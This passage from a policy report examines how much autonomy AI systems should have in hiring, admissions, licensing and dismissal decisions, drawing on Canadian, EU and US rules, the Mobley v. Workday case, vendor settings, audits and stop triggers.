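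| University admission | A year, or a preferred career | Until the course fills or starts | Next year, or elsewhere | Thousands | Little | Wrong rejections rarely |
| Professional licence | Months of income, sometimes a career | Yes, but not the lost months | A retake | Thousands | Serious, if incompetent people pass | Wrong passes sometimes, after someone gets hurt |
| Dismissal | A livelihood | Sometimes, by reinstatement | Other employers, with a worse record | Usually one, but hundreds in a layoff | Some, if a dangerous employee stays | Often, because the employee knows the facts |

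The parts conflict most clearly in the second and last rows. A dismissal does far more harm to each person than a résumé screen does, but the dismissed person can often show what went wrong. A résumé screen can wrongly reject hundreds of people in an hour without anyone finding out. In licensing, the candidate's interests conflict with the public's. A board could make it easier to pass on a second look to protect candidates, or harder to protect patients.

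Averaging risk scores can hide a serious risk. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the scale of potential harm, and put any agent with at least one 3 in the highest risk tier. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would average only 1.17, which looks harmless. But putting every agent with a 3 in the same tier is too coarse for selection. A résumé screen would probably get a 3 for scale and a dismissal system a 3 for reversibility, yet they need different protections. The most useful protection for the résumé screen is a careful check of the cut score, because one mistake there affects thousands, while the dismissal system needs someone to catch errors before they take effect, because its decisions are hard to undo.

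### Canada's four impact levels

The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), recommends oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and robust processes for high-risk uses and lighter ones elsewhere. A deployer still needs to know how much oversight each level of risk requires. Canada's federal government has one of the most definite answers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The percentages below come from the current version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

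| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Share of possible points | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0 to 25% | The system |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | 26 to 50% | The system |
| III | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | 51 to 75% | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76 to 100% | A person makes the final decision |

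The last column uses the directive's text before its latest amendment, which took effect on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule for the upper two levels and added that people must be able to override the system at the lower two. The assessment tool, last updated in May 2026, still requires more human involvement at higher levels.

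The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists AI tools that screen résumés for interviews among the systems the directive covers. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, but it does not apply to a program that only enforces a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18.

The level depends on more than severity, so two systems with equally severe effects can end up on different levels. Only 52 of the questionnaire's 169 possible risk points concern the impact of the decision, slightly fewer than the 55 for data. A system with every impact point and no others would score 31%, which is Level II, and could make final decisions by itself. That case is unlikely, because a system with grave effects usually also handles personal data and scores points in other areas. Departments must also choose the option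 with the fewest points when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing about a risk lowers the score.

Good administration can lower the level too. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation measures, such as consultations and audit trails, gets 15% off its risk score. A system with 95 risk points would be at 56%, in Level III. The deduction brings it to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it in Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Audit trails are worth having, but they don't make a wrong refusal less harmful to the person refused.

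The Secretariat applied an earlier version of the questionnaire to its plan to use Knockri, an AI product that scores recorded interviews, with about 350 candidates for administrative and executive posts. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put the pilot at Level I, with 33 risk points reduced to 28. Staff answered that the stakes were not very high. They also answered that the effects were reversible, because human resources advisers would review every result.

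That explanation confuses reversibility with approval. If an adviser agrees with a wrong score and the department fills the post, the review has not made the rejection any easier to undo. The reasoning is also circular, because review by advisers helped to justify a low level, which would then permit the department to drop the review. Departments must update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. This should prevent the problem, provided somebody recognises that ending human review is such a change.

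The assessment also expected little or no effect on candidates' economic interests, partly because the number of job openings stays the same whatever the selection procedure. That is true of the labour market as a whole, but not of a candidate who would otherwise have got the job. The plan was more cautious than Level I required, since candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead and could appeal. The *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* for the same project gave more weight to the risks, warning of unfair discrimination and of results that candidates might find hard to challenge.

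### Rules that start from the use

The EU's AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk rather than scoring severity case by case. In employment, the list includes systems used to filter applications, evaluate candidates, or decide on promotion or dismissal. In education, it includes systems used to decide admission or evaluate learning outcomes. The duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027.

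A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person's assessment. A program that puts applications into a standard format might qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work. Most suitability scores do this, so few employers that rank applicants by AI will be able to use the exception.

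A list is easier to apply than a questionnaire with 169 points, but it draws cruder distinctions. The Act classes both a first résumé screen and a dismissal system as high-risk and imposes the same basic duties for each. An AI-marked practice test could arguably count as evaluating learning outcomes, although almost nothing depends on it, but the list doesn't expressly name professional licences. The Act's oversight duties don't require a person to approve each decision, so a deployer can't tell from the high-risk label alone how much autonomy to permit.

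American states make finer distinctions between employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to National Law Review, an employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. Employers also can't use a system whose output a reviewer can't independently verify, according to a separate National Law Review article.

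These requirements don't cover hiring. California's privacy rules cover hiring, but not where a person is genuinely involved in the decision. The state's civil rights regulations apply even when a system only facilitates a decision. They prohibit discrimination but don't require a person to corroborate each rejection.

Colorado's SB 26-189 puts human involvement after the decision. From 1 January 2027, when technology has materially influenced a consequential decision with an adverse outcome, the employer must notify the person within 30 days. The person may then correct inaccurate data and request human review and reconsideration. Because review comes after the decision, an error can do more harm in hiring than in licensing. Thirty days is soon enough for a licence candidate who is waiting for a retake anyway, but an employer may well have filled the job by then.

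Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 took effect first, on 1 October 2026. It applies where technology is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision and requires employers to explain when technology has influenced one. An explanation helps an applicant who wants to object, but it doesn't by itself enable a person to change the result.

### Is rejection less severe than dismissal?

California decided to require corroboration for dismissal but not for hiring, which suggests the premise that rejecting an applicant is less severe than dismissing an employee. Many people would accept that premise without much thought.

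When one employer makes a mistake about one person, wrongly dismissing an employee usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting an applicant. The employee may have a mortgage and children who depend on her wages, and may have left another job to take this one. The applicant keeps whatever income she had. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 are qualified, and hires 140 of the qualified ones. If all 2,000 reached the interview stage and had equal chances there, each would have a 7% chance of a job. A wrong rejection takes away that chance, whereas a wrong dismissal takes away a job the employee already has.

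The number of people a screen wrongly rejects narrows the gap in severity between rejecting applicants and dismissing employees. With a cut score of 0.5, the system wrongly rejects 600 qualified people, who would have got about 42 of the 140 jobs between them. Other qualified people fill those jobs, so this is not as bad as 42 wrong dismissals. But the employer will probably never know that its screen had this effect, whereas it would certainly investigate if it discovered that it had wrongly dismissed 42 people in one afternoon.

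The premise also depends on rejected applicants being able to try elsewhere. Suppose the 2,000 qualified people all apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screen wrongly rejects 30% of them, as a cut of 0.5 does in the example. If the screens' errors are unrelated, about five people fail all five. If the employers all use the same system and cut score, and the system gives each person the same score every time, 600 people fail all five. Each employer wrongly rejects 30% in both cases, so none could tell from its own records that the other four had rejected the same 600 people.

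Real employers fall between these extremes, because they advertise different jobs and often adjust their systems. Still, the severity of a rejection depends partly on how many other employers use the same system, which an employer may not know and can't control. The developer is more likely to know, since it may serve all five employers.

A single large employer can create the same problem without a shared vendor. The Public Service Commission of Canada plans central recruitment and assessment for common federal posts, partly because a third of the applicants to the most common advertisements also applied for similar posts. Central assessment would spare them from taking similar tests several times. But one bad result could also lead to rejection for every post filled through that assessment, unless candidates have a reasonable way to retake it.

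### Mobley v. Workday

In an American lawsuit, Derek Mobley alleges that the AI tools in Workday's widely used hiring software discriminate by race, age and disability because they reflect employers' biases and learn from biased data. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software, which employers use to receive and process applications, and got none. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

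In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let Mobley invite other applicants to opt in to his age claim as a collective action. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that he had proposed including everyone aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations".

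Workday argued that its tools could affect applicants differently depending on the employer. The judge rejected this as a reason to refuse collective treatment, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). She also considered differences in the applicants' qualifications immaterial at that stage, because they shared the injury of being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that she thought common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact (the legal term for adverse impact) on older applicants, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. On this reasoning, having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't prevent a claim about the system's recommendations.

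Workday stated in its filings that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Many of these applications came from the same people, and recruiters may have made a large share of the rejections without any AI recommendation, so the total is not a count of people whom an AI system rejected. Workday cited the figure to argue that notifying "hundreds of millions" of people would be impractical. JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* quotes Judge Lin's reply that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

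The May 2025 order was preliminary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as the first of two steps, with a standard that is easy to meet. Once the parties have exchanged evidence, Workday can argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for one case. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Wiggins Childs, lawyers on the applicants' side.

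The judge has since ruled for the applicants twice more. On 22 June 2026 she granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss but let the claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She found the alleged link to California sufficient because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from there. She had also ruled that applicants, as well as employees, may bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed with her reading, holding that the relevant provision protects only employees.

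No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and a win for Mobley would address only part of the problem of repeated rejection. If a system rejected the same qualified person at every employer because of an unusual job title, it would harm her as much as discrimination would, but she would have no discrimination claim unless the error affected a protected group more than others.

The premise therefore holds for one rejection among many independent ones, but weakens as more employers share a system. California may still be right to demand more before a dismissal, but a deployer shouldn't treat a résumé screen as a minor decision just because each applicant loses only a small chance.

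### When review lowers accuracy

The Canadian directive and SB 947 both require a person to be involved when a decision could have severe effects. Yet reviewers often make decisions less accurate, particularly when they see only the information the system has already used. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, reviewers add 30 more errors than they correct. This hardly matters if each error wastes an evening, but if each ends a career, review has ended 30 more careers than it saved. Because severity makes bad review more harmful, it can't by itself justify adding a reviewer.

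A defender of review can reply that errors differ in kind. A reviewer might introduce a dozen arguable misjudgements but prevent one absurd decision, such as dismissing an employee for absence while she was in hospital, and some institutions would reasonably accept that. Severe decisions also tend to be rarer, which leaves more time for each, and the reviewer may know things that the system doesn't. SB 947's examples of corroborating material include managers' evaluations, an employee's work and interviews with witnesses. A recruiter screening 10,000 strangers has no comparable evidence. California's distinction between dismissal and hiring may therefore be easier to justify by what a reviewer can find out than by how severe the decision is.

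The Act also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the data that produced the system's output. This is a weakness, because a manager who rereads the same attendance log will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. An employer that wants useful review should insist on evidence from another source.

Where no such evidence exists, another way to respond to severity is to require *stricter evidence* before letting a system decide. If independent checks of a random sample of decisions find no errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 divided by the number checked. The deployer would need to check 59 decisions without finding an error to show that the rate is below 5%, which might be enough for a practice test, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. An exam board can check 299 results in a week, but an employer that dismisses 20 people a year would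 need about 15 years, and would surely have replaced the system by then. When decisions are rare and severe, a deployer may never have enough evidence to justify full autonomy.

A second test can protect candidates better than a second reading of the first one. With a cut of 0.5, the system wrongly rejects 600 of the 2,000 qualified applicants and wrongly passes 600 of the 8,000 others. Suppose the 8,000 people who fail can take a short work test with the same error rates but unrelated errors, and anyone who passes it advances. False rejections fall from 600 to 180, while false acceptances rise from 600 to 1,155. If each false rejection counts as 3 and each false acceptance as 1, the total falls from 2,400 to 1,695. The test is worth giving if it costs less than about 0.09 per person in the same units, which is under a third of the 0.3 assumed earlier for a recruiter's review.

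When false acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections, the institution should require candidates to pass both tests. In the example, this would cut false acceptances to 45 but raise false rejections to 1,020. That might be sensible for licensing pilots, but it would be a bad way to choose people for a first interview.

The second test must collect new evidence. If the system reads the same résumé again, it will make the same errors and delay the decision without helping the applicant.

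A *right to retake* gives candidates another chance without reopening the first decision. It works well for tests, where people can also improve between attempts. But it also helps unqualified candidates pass. An unqualified candidate who has a 7.5% chance of passing each time, and learns nothing between attempts, has a 32% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A licensing body therefore has good reason to limit retakes, require a wait, or ask for further training after several failures, while a school has no such reason to limit a practice test.

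### Limits for the five decisions

These considerations suggest the following upper limits on a system's autonomy in individual cases. The limits are judgements, and a deployer with unusually good or bad evidence could reasonably choose differently.

| Decision | Most autonomy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Practice test | The system decides alone | Students can see the answers and try again |
| First résumé screen | The system decides, subject to appeal | Appeals or a second test come before the employer fills the places, and staff check some rejected applicants at random |
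| University admission | The system decides clear cases only | Tutors consider applicants in the review band before places run out |
| Professional licence | The system decides, subject to appeal | People set the cut score, the exam has strong evidence behind it, and candidates can retake it within limits |
| Dismissal | A person decides | The person has evidence from outside the system |

The limits depend on the evidence used and how soon a candidate can try again, as well as on the size of the loss. A wrongly failed nurse may lose more than a wrongly rejected student, but the table permits more autonomy in licensing. A licensing exam asks every candidate questions about the work, the board can check thousands of results, and candidates who fail can try again within months. University applicants submit essays and references that are harder to score and check, and they may have to wait a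 year for another chance. A licensing board that wanted a system to judge nurses from personal statements should face a much stricter limit.

For a résumé screen, the limit should also depend on who else uses the system. If applicants can easily go to employers with different systems, an appeal is probably enough. If one system screens applicants for most of the nurses' jobs in a region, a wrong rejection is nearly as serious as losing a licence, so employers should offer every rejected applicant a second test that doesn't depend on that system.

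An employer planning a layoff may want a system to choose 400 employees at once. Each employee loses as much as in any other dismissal, and one badly chosen criterion can affect them all. Someone should examine the criteria before the system ranks anybody, and a manager who knows the employee's work should still decide each case. At an hour each, these decisions would take 400 hours, less time than properly reading 10,000 applications.

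## Who controls the settings, and how autonomy is checked and withdrawn

A limit on autonomy works only if somebody builds it into the system's settings, and deployers rarely control all those settings. Recruitment software often comes from two companies, one that supplies a language model and a vendor that builds the hiring product around it. Either company can forbid a use in its terms, and the vendor can also block it in the software or set a default that the employer may change.

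### What the model companies allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict automated decisions about employment, but they ask for different amounts of human involvement.

The most detailed rule is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. It covers screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting job candidates, dismissing workers, admitting students and granting professional licences. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and the user must tell the applicant that AI was involved. The policy exempts multiple-choice exams and cases where the model applies a fixed rule without judging the individual.

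*Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, dates this version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited the requirements to outputs that consumers see, so an employer's internal screening tool was probably exempt then but isn't now.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, forbid automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in areas that include employment and education. They don't define review or require it before the action, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners. A separate clause forbids evaluating people on their "personal traits". Read literally, this could rule out a suitability score based on a personality test.

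Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is looser. It forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision" in high-risk domains. Its examples of such domains include employment but not education.

The differences matter for the 10,000 applicants in the running example. The answers below are readings of the policies, and the companies might interpret them differently.

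| Policy | May the system advance Group A alone? | May it reject Group D alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No |
| OpenAI | Probably not | No, unless a later review is enough |
| Google | Probably, since advancing harms nobody's rights directly | Perhaps, if a person supervises the process |

Anthropic lets some wholly favourable decisions take effect without review, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. This exception does not cover hiring or admission, so a hiring or admissions system that advances people but never rejects them still needs a reviewer. That is reasonable where places are limited, because giving one applicant a place can leave another without one.

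These policies set out what the companies require but don't show whether customers comply. Anthropic says that it monitors use and may suspend violators, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated detection and human review. None of the policies gives figures for enforcement against employers. A model company may be able to see that someone is submitting résumés for scoring, but the recruiter does the review in somebody else's software, so the company would find it hard to tell whether the recruiter reads the files or just clicks "confirm".

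### What the recruitment software allows

A vendor can enforce a rule more directly by removing the option that would break it. Vervoe, which sells skills tests, lets an employer automatically reject everyone below a minimum score. But according to Vervoe's *Automatically Progress or Reject Candidates Based on Assessment Scores*, the option disappears if any question needs AI grading or manual review.

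The recruitment software company Ashby keeps its rejection rules separate from its AI. According to Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications*, the employer writes rules about answers on the application form, and the software applies them only when a candidate submits an application. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* describes an AI function that marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided. The guide describes no way for the AI to reject anyone by itself, but a recruiter can filter candidates by these results and act on the whole list at once. A hurried recruiter can therefore still reject hundreds of candidates based on the AI's assessments.

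USA Staffing, the hiring system that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) provides to federal agencies, has stronger controls on who sets the cut score for assessments whose scores staff enter or import. According to OPM's *How is a Manual Assessment passing score set up in USA Staffing?*, only office administrators can set a passing score unless the agency gives other staff permission. OPM advises against changing the score after a job announcement opens. If someone does, the system re-rates every applicant and logs the change, and that person must document the reason. The score must also fall within the range of possible raw scores, according to OPM's *Passing Score Criteria Overview*, but that would still allow a cut score that almost nobody reaches.

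| System | What the developer locks | What it sets by default | What the deployer may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vervoe | No automatic rejection if any question needs AI grading or manual review | Automatic rejection is off | The minimum score and the rejection email |
| Ashby's form rules | Rules run only when a candidate applies | No rules until the employer writes them | The questions, the answers that lead to rejection and the delay before the email |
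| Ashby's AI review | No automatic rejection by AI, as far as the guide describes | Off until an administrator enables it | The criteria, including any that the software flags as possibly discriminatory |
| USA Staffing | The possible range of the cut, and a log of changes | Only office administrators can set a cut | The cut, even after the announcement opens |

Other systems leave more to the employer. Workday's *Steps* (2024) describes rules that advance or decline candidates at any stage, including rules based on assessment results. According to Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions* (2026), any recruiter working on a job can set up rules that reject candidates without manual review.

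These are all vendors' descriptions of their own products. The nearest thing to an outside check comes from the ICO. It had noted in earlier work that many vendors didn't design or market their scoring tools to make decisions, but its later conversations with employers suggested that some were using them that way.

A vendor's lock doesn't settle the employer's legal position either. According to the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a tool that rejects everyone below a minimum suitability score makes solely automated decisions. A tool that rejects people who answer no to a mandatory yes-or-no requirement does not, because a person fixed the response in advance. An employer that uses Vervoe to reject everyone who scores below 70% on a skills test is therefore probably making solely automated decisions, even though no AI graded the test. Ashby's rules can also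 make such decisions, because one option goes well beyond a yes-or-no requirement and rejects answers that are merely similar to a chosen word. For example, "local" can count as a match for "localization".

Control of each setting should depend on what the developer and the deployer each know. The developer knows when the model changes and can compare many employers, so it should lock the decision log, announce new versions in advance and block automatic rejection for any score it hasn't tested for that purpose. The deployer knows the job and should choose the cut score. If the developer chose one cut score for all its clients, the same qualified people could fail at every one of them. Automatic rejection should be off by default, and turning it on should require a named person and a recorded reason. Reducing autonomy should be easy. ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports that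 some employers had disabled functions their hiring managers didn't need.

### Auditing the rejections

Suppose the employer sends Groups B and C to recruiters and lets the system reject all 6,000 people in Group D. To estimate how many of those rejections are wrong, staff draw 300 at random and assess each person properly, perhaps with a short work test and a phone call. Since 200 of the 6,000 are qualified, staff should find about 10 qualified people in the sample.

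If staff find 10 qualified people among the 300, they can estimate that 3.3% of the whole group is qualified, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 6%. That is 200 wrongly rejected people, with an interval of roughly 100 to 360. The range is wide, but it rules out a disaster such as 1,000. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the width of the range. If staff find nobody qualified, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, which is 60 people.

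At 20 minutes a person, the audit takes 100 hours. Reading all 6,000 files for three minutes each would take 300 hours and provide weaker evidence about each person.

Auditors' mistakes can badly distort the result because so few people in Group D are qualified. An auditor who is wrong in 5% of cases will recognise 9 or 10 of the 10 qualified people but also judge 14 or 15 of the other 290 to be qualified. From that total of about 24, the employer would estimate 480 wrongful rejections instead of 200. The employer should therefore have a second person assess everyone the first auditor considers qualified. It should also mix in some files from people who advanced, so that auditors can't assume every file belongs to someone who failed.

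A random sample will also contain few members of a small group. If 5% of the people in Group D are over 60, the sample will include about 15 of them. If none of those 15 were qualified, the employer could conclude only that the share of qualified people among Group D's over-60s is probably below 18%. An employer worried about older applicants therefore needs to draw extra cases from the over-60s in Group D.

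Checking the people who advanced can't replace this audit. If staff assessed 300 people from Group A, they would find about 30 who weren't qualified. That is useful evidence about false acceptances, but the result would be the same whether Group D contained 200 qualified people or 2,000.

### Triggers that suspend automatic decisions

An audit can take weeks, and a faulty system can reject thousands of people in that time. The employer can detect changes in scores, pass rates and the ratios between groups sooner, because it can calculate them without knowing who is qualified.

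Suppose 1,000 applications arrive each week and 60% normally fall in Group D. That share will usually vary between 57% and 63% by chance alone. Similarly, the share that the system advances automatically, normally 10%, should stay between about 8% and 12%. If Group D's share reaches 66%, the developer may have updated the model, the advertisement may have reached different people, or applicants may have started using a new writing tool. The scores may still be right, but the employer's evidence for that came from different conditions.

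Ratios between groups need more care. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply each week, and applicants in both groups have a 10% chance of advancing automatically. In about one week in four, the lower pass rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one just by chance. People will soon ignore a trigger that goes off that often. Combining ten weeks of applications would make this false alarm very rare, so the employer should use running totals and suspend decisions only if the gap is also statistically significant.

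The program that watches for these changes should be separate from the system that scores people. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where work always stops for a person, from an escalation, which happens when the AI judges that it shouldn't continue alone. A review band works like an escalation because it depends on the system's own uncertainty, so a system that gives a whole group of applicants wrong scores with high confidence will not escalate their cases.

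When a trigger fires, the software should hold new rejections until a person has investigated. Turning off Ashby's rules stops further automatic rejections but doesn't reverse earlier ones, though staff can search for the people affected. Ashby lets employers delay rejection emails by a set number of business days and cancel them before they are sent. With a delay of five business days, an employer that checks its figures every week could catch many faulty rejections before the applicants are told. Someone without a hiring target should decide when to resume automatic rejections.

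### Override logs and appeals

A log of overrides should record the score, the recommendation, the final decision, the reason, and the model version and cut score in use. One employer in the ICO's case studies didn't track how often reviewers offered jobs to people with red scores, so it couldn't tell whether those scores were reliable. If recruiters keep overriding rejections of former soldiers and most of them do well at interview, the system probably scores military careers too low. The log won't show errors in cases that nobody reviews, which is another reason to audit Group D.

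Appeals let applicants point out what the system missed, but they only help if the person hearing them can reverse the result and a place is still available. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* found that employers didn't always fully apply the safeguards that British law requires for solely automated decisions.

The number of successful appeals is a very poor measure of the number of errors. Suppose 5% of the 200 qualified people in Group D appeal and all of them succeed. The employer could report 10 errors in 6,000 rejections, or 0.17%, when the true rate is 3.3%. The success rate of appeals doesn't measure the error rate either. If 1% of the unqualified people also appeal and fail, the success rate is 10 out of 68, or 15%.

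Many people won't appeal because they don't know how close they came or that a machine rejected them. OPM's *What happens if I fail the assessments* tells candidates for federal jobs that OPM doesn't share cut scores or individual results, to keep the process fair. OPM also reuses results for 12 months, during which candidates can't retake the assessment, so a wrong result could affect several applications. Secrecy may protect the test from coaching, but a candidate who doesn't know her score has little basis for challenging it.

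Employers can use one successful appeal to help other applicants. If an applicant shows that the system misread her career break, staff should search the other rejections for career breaks and reopen those cases too.

### Giving autonomy in stages

An employer can give a system autonomy gradually, first running it silently alongside recruiters, then letting it recommend, and later letting it decide the clear cases. Zheng and colleagues argue that separating what a system is permitted to do from what it is capable of doing allows an organisation to raise or lower the system's autonomy in steps.

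| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The system scores everyone, but recruiters decide without seeing the scores | The scores match the results of proper assessments, including those of randomly chosen people whom the system would have rejected |
| Recommending | The system recommends and a recruiter approves each result | Recruiters decide at least as well with the recommendations as without them, and they correct too few errors in the clear cases to justify the time |
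| Deciding clear cases | The system decides outside the review band | To stay at this stage, audits must remain within the employer's limit and no trigger must fire |

A system can agree with recruiters by copying their mistakes, so agreement alone is not enough evidence to move it out of the silent stage. The employer also needs to assess some people whom both the recruiters and the system would have rejected.

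At the recommending stage, the employer can work out what routine approval achieves. Suppose recruiters spend 300 hours on Group D and override 120 rejections, and 40 of those 120 people are qualified. The recruiters spend seven and a half hours reading for each qualified person they find, and the employer also interviews 80 unqualified people. With the costs used earlier, the 6,000 reviews cost 1,800 and prevent errors worth only 120. An employer that considers false rejections much worse might still continue the reviews.

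If a trigger fires while the system is deciding clear cases, the employer should normally go back to having recruiters approve its recommendations. If the scores themselves are in doubt, the employer should instead hide them and return to the silent stage, because reviewers tend to follow even biased recommendations and their approval may not protect anyone. It should do the same after a major model update, because its evidence is about the old model.

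Returning to human review also requires staff. If the employer has dismissed the recruiters who used to read Group D's files, it won't have the 300 hours of recruiter time it needs when a trigger fires. It needs trained staff in reserve or enough time in the schedule to delay decisions.

### Three configurations

The settings below show how these controls can work together. The numbers are examples, and an institution with different evidence or costs should choose others.

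| Setting | Licensing examination | First screen of 10,000 applicants | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cut score | An expert panel recommends it and the licensing board adopts it | Managers choose the error costs and approve the cut of 0.25 that the system calculates | Managers and staff representatives choose the score at which the system alerts a manager |
| Permitted range | None; the cut stays fixed until the next scheduled review | The cut stays at 0.25; the system may widen the review band but not narrow it | None |
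| Review band | No human review; uncertain candidates get more questions | Scores from 0.1 to 0.7, which cover Groups B and C | Every case |
| Outcomes that need approval | Results with a suspected technical fault or cheating | Every result in the review band | Every dismissal |
| Audit sample | 300 results a month, which a separate program rescores | 300 of the 6,000 automatic rejections | Every dismissal, with comparable employees whom the system did not flag |
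| Stop trigger | The monthly pass rate differs by three points from a year earlier | 18 qualified people in the audit sample, or an unexplained shift in scores, pass rates or group ratios | One dismissal based on wrong data |
| Appeal | A person rechecks the result, and candidates can retake the exam after 45 days | A recruiter decides within ten working days, with 20 interview places held back | A manager from another department decides before the dismissal takes effect |

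In a licensing examination, the profession has to defend the standard, so its experts and board set the cut score and the AI system can't change it. Borderline candidates get extra questions instead of human review, as in the NCLEX, but a person should look into suspected faults or cheating, which the score can't explain. Rescoring 300 results can reveal software errors, though the board also needs later disciplinary records to learn whether the exam passes unsafe nurses. With 5,000 candidates a month and a pass rate of about 85%, the rate would rarely differ by more than 1.5 percentage points between two months by chance. A three-point difference might mean a wrong answer key or leaked questions, so the board should withhold results while it investigates and leave the cut score unchanged. A recheck can correct marking errors, and a retake limits the harm from a bad day.

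In the first screen, managers choose the error costs because these depend on what matters to the employer and the applicants, and the system can do the arithmetic. The system may widen the review band when recruiters have time, since that leaves it fewer decisions, but not narrow it, since that would reject more people unseen. Recruiters approve results in the band, where new evidence is most likely to change a decision, and should phone referees or set a short work test rather than just reread the application. The audit covers automatic rejections because nobody would otherwise notice errors there. If the usual 3.3% of Group D are qualified, a sample of 300 would contain 18 or more qualified people only about 1% of the time. The other triggers can catch a problem before the audit ends. If 5% of the qualified people in Group D appeal, 10 will need places, so holding 20 places leaves some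 room. An employer whose system runs on Anthropic's models couldn't use this configuration, because a person would have to review Groups A and D as well.

When a system flags employees for possible dismissal, a high score is only a reason for a manager to investigate. Staff representatives help to set the alert level because they may know of innocent reasons for a pattern in the records, and the level stays fixed so that the system doesn't gradually flag more people. The manager reviews every case and must approve any dismissal, because the consequences are severe and the manager can usually get evidence from outside the system, such as by asking the employee why she was absent. Dismissals are usually too rare for a sample to reveal much, so the employer should audit every one. Comparing dismissed employees with similar ones whom the system didn't flag can show whether it treats the same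 conduct differently. With so few cases, the employer can't wait for a change in rates, so one dismissal based on wrong data should stop the alerts until someone has found the cause and checked earlier cases for it. Any appeal is heard before the dismissal takes effect, while the employee is still on the payroll, because even reinstatement may not make up for months without wages.
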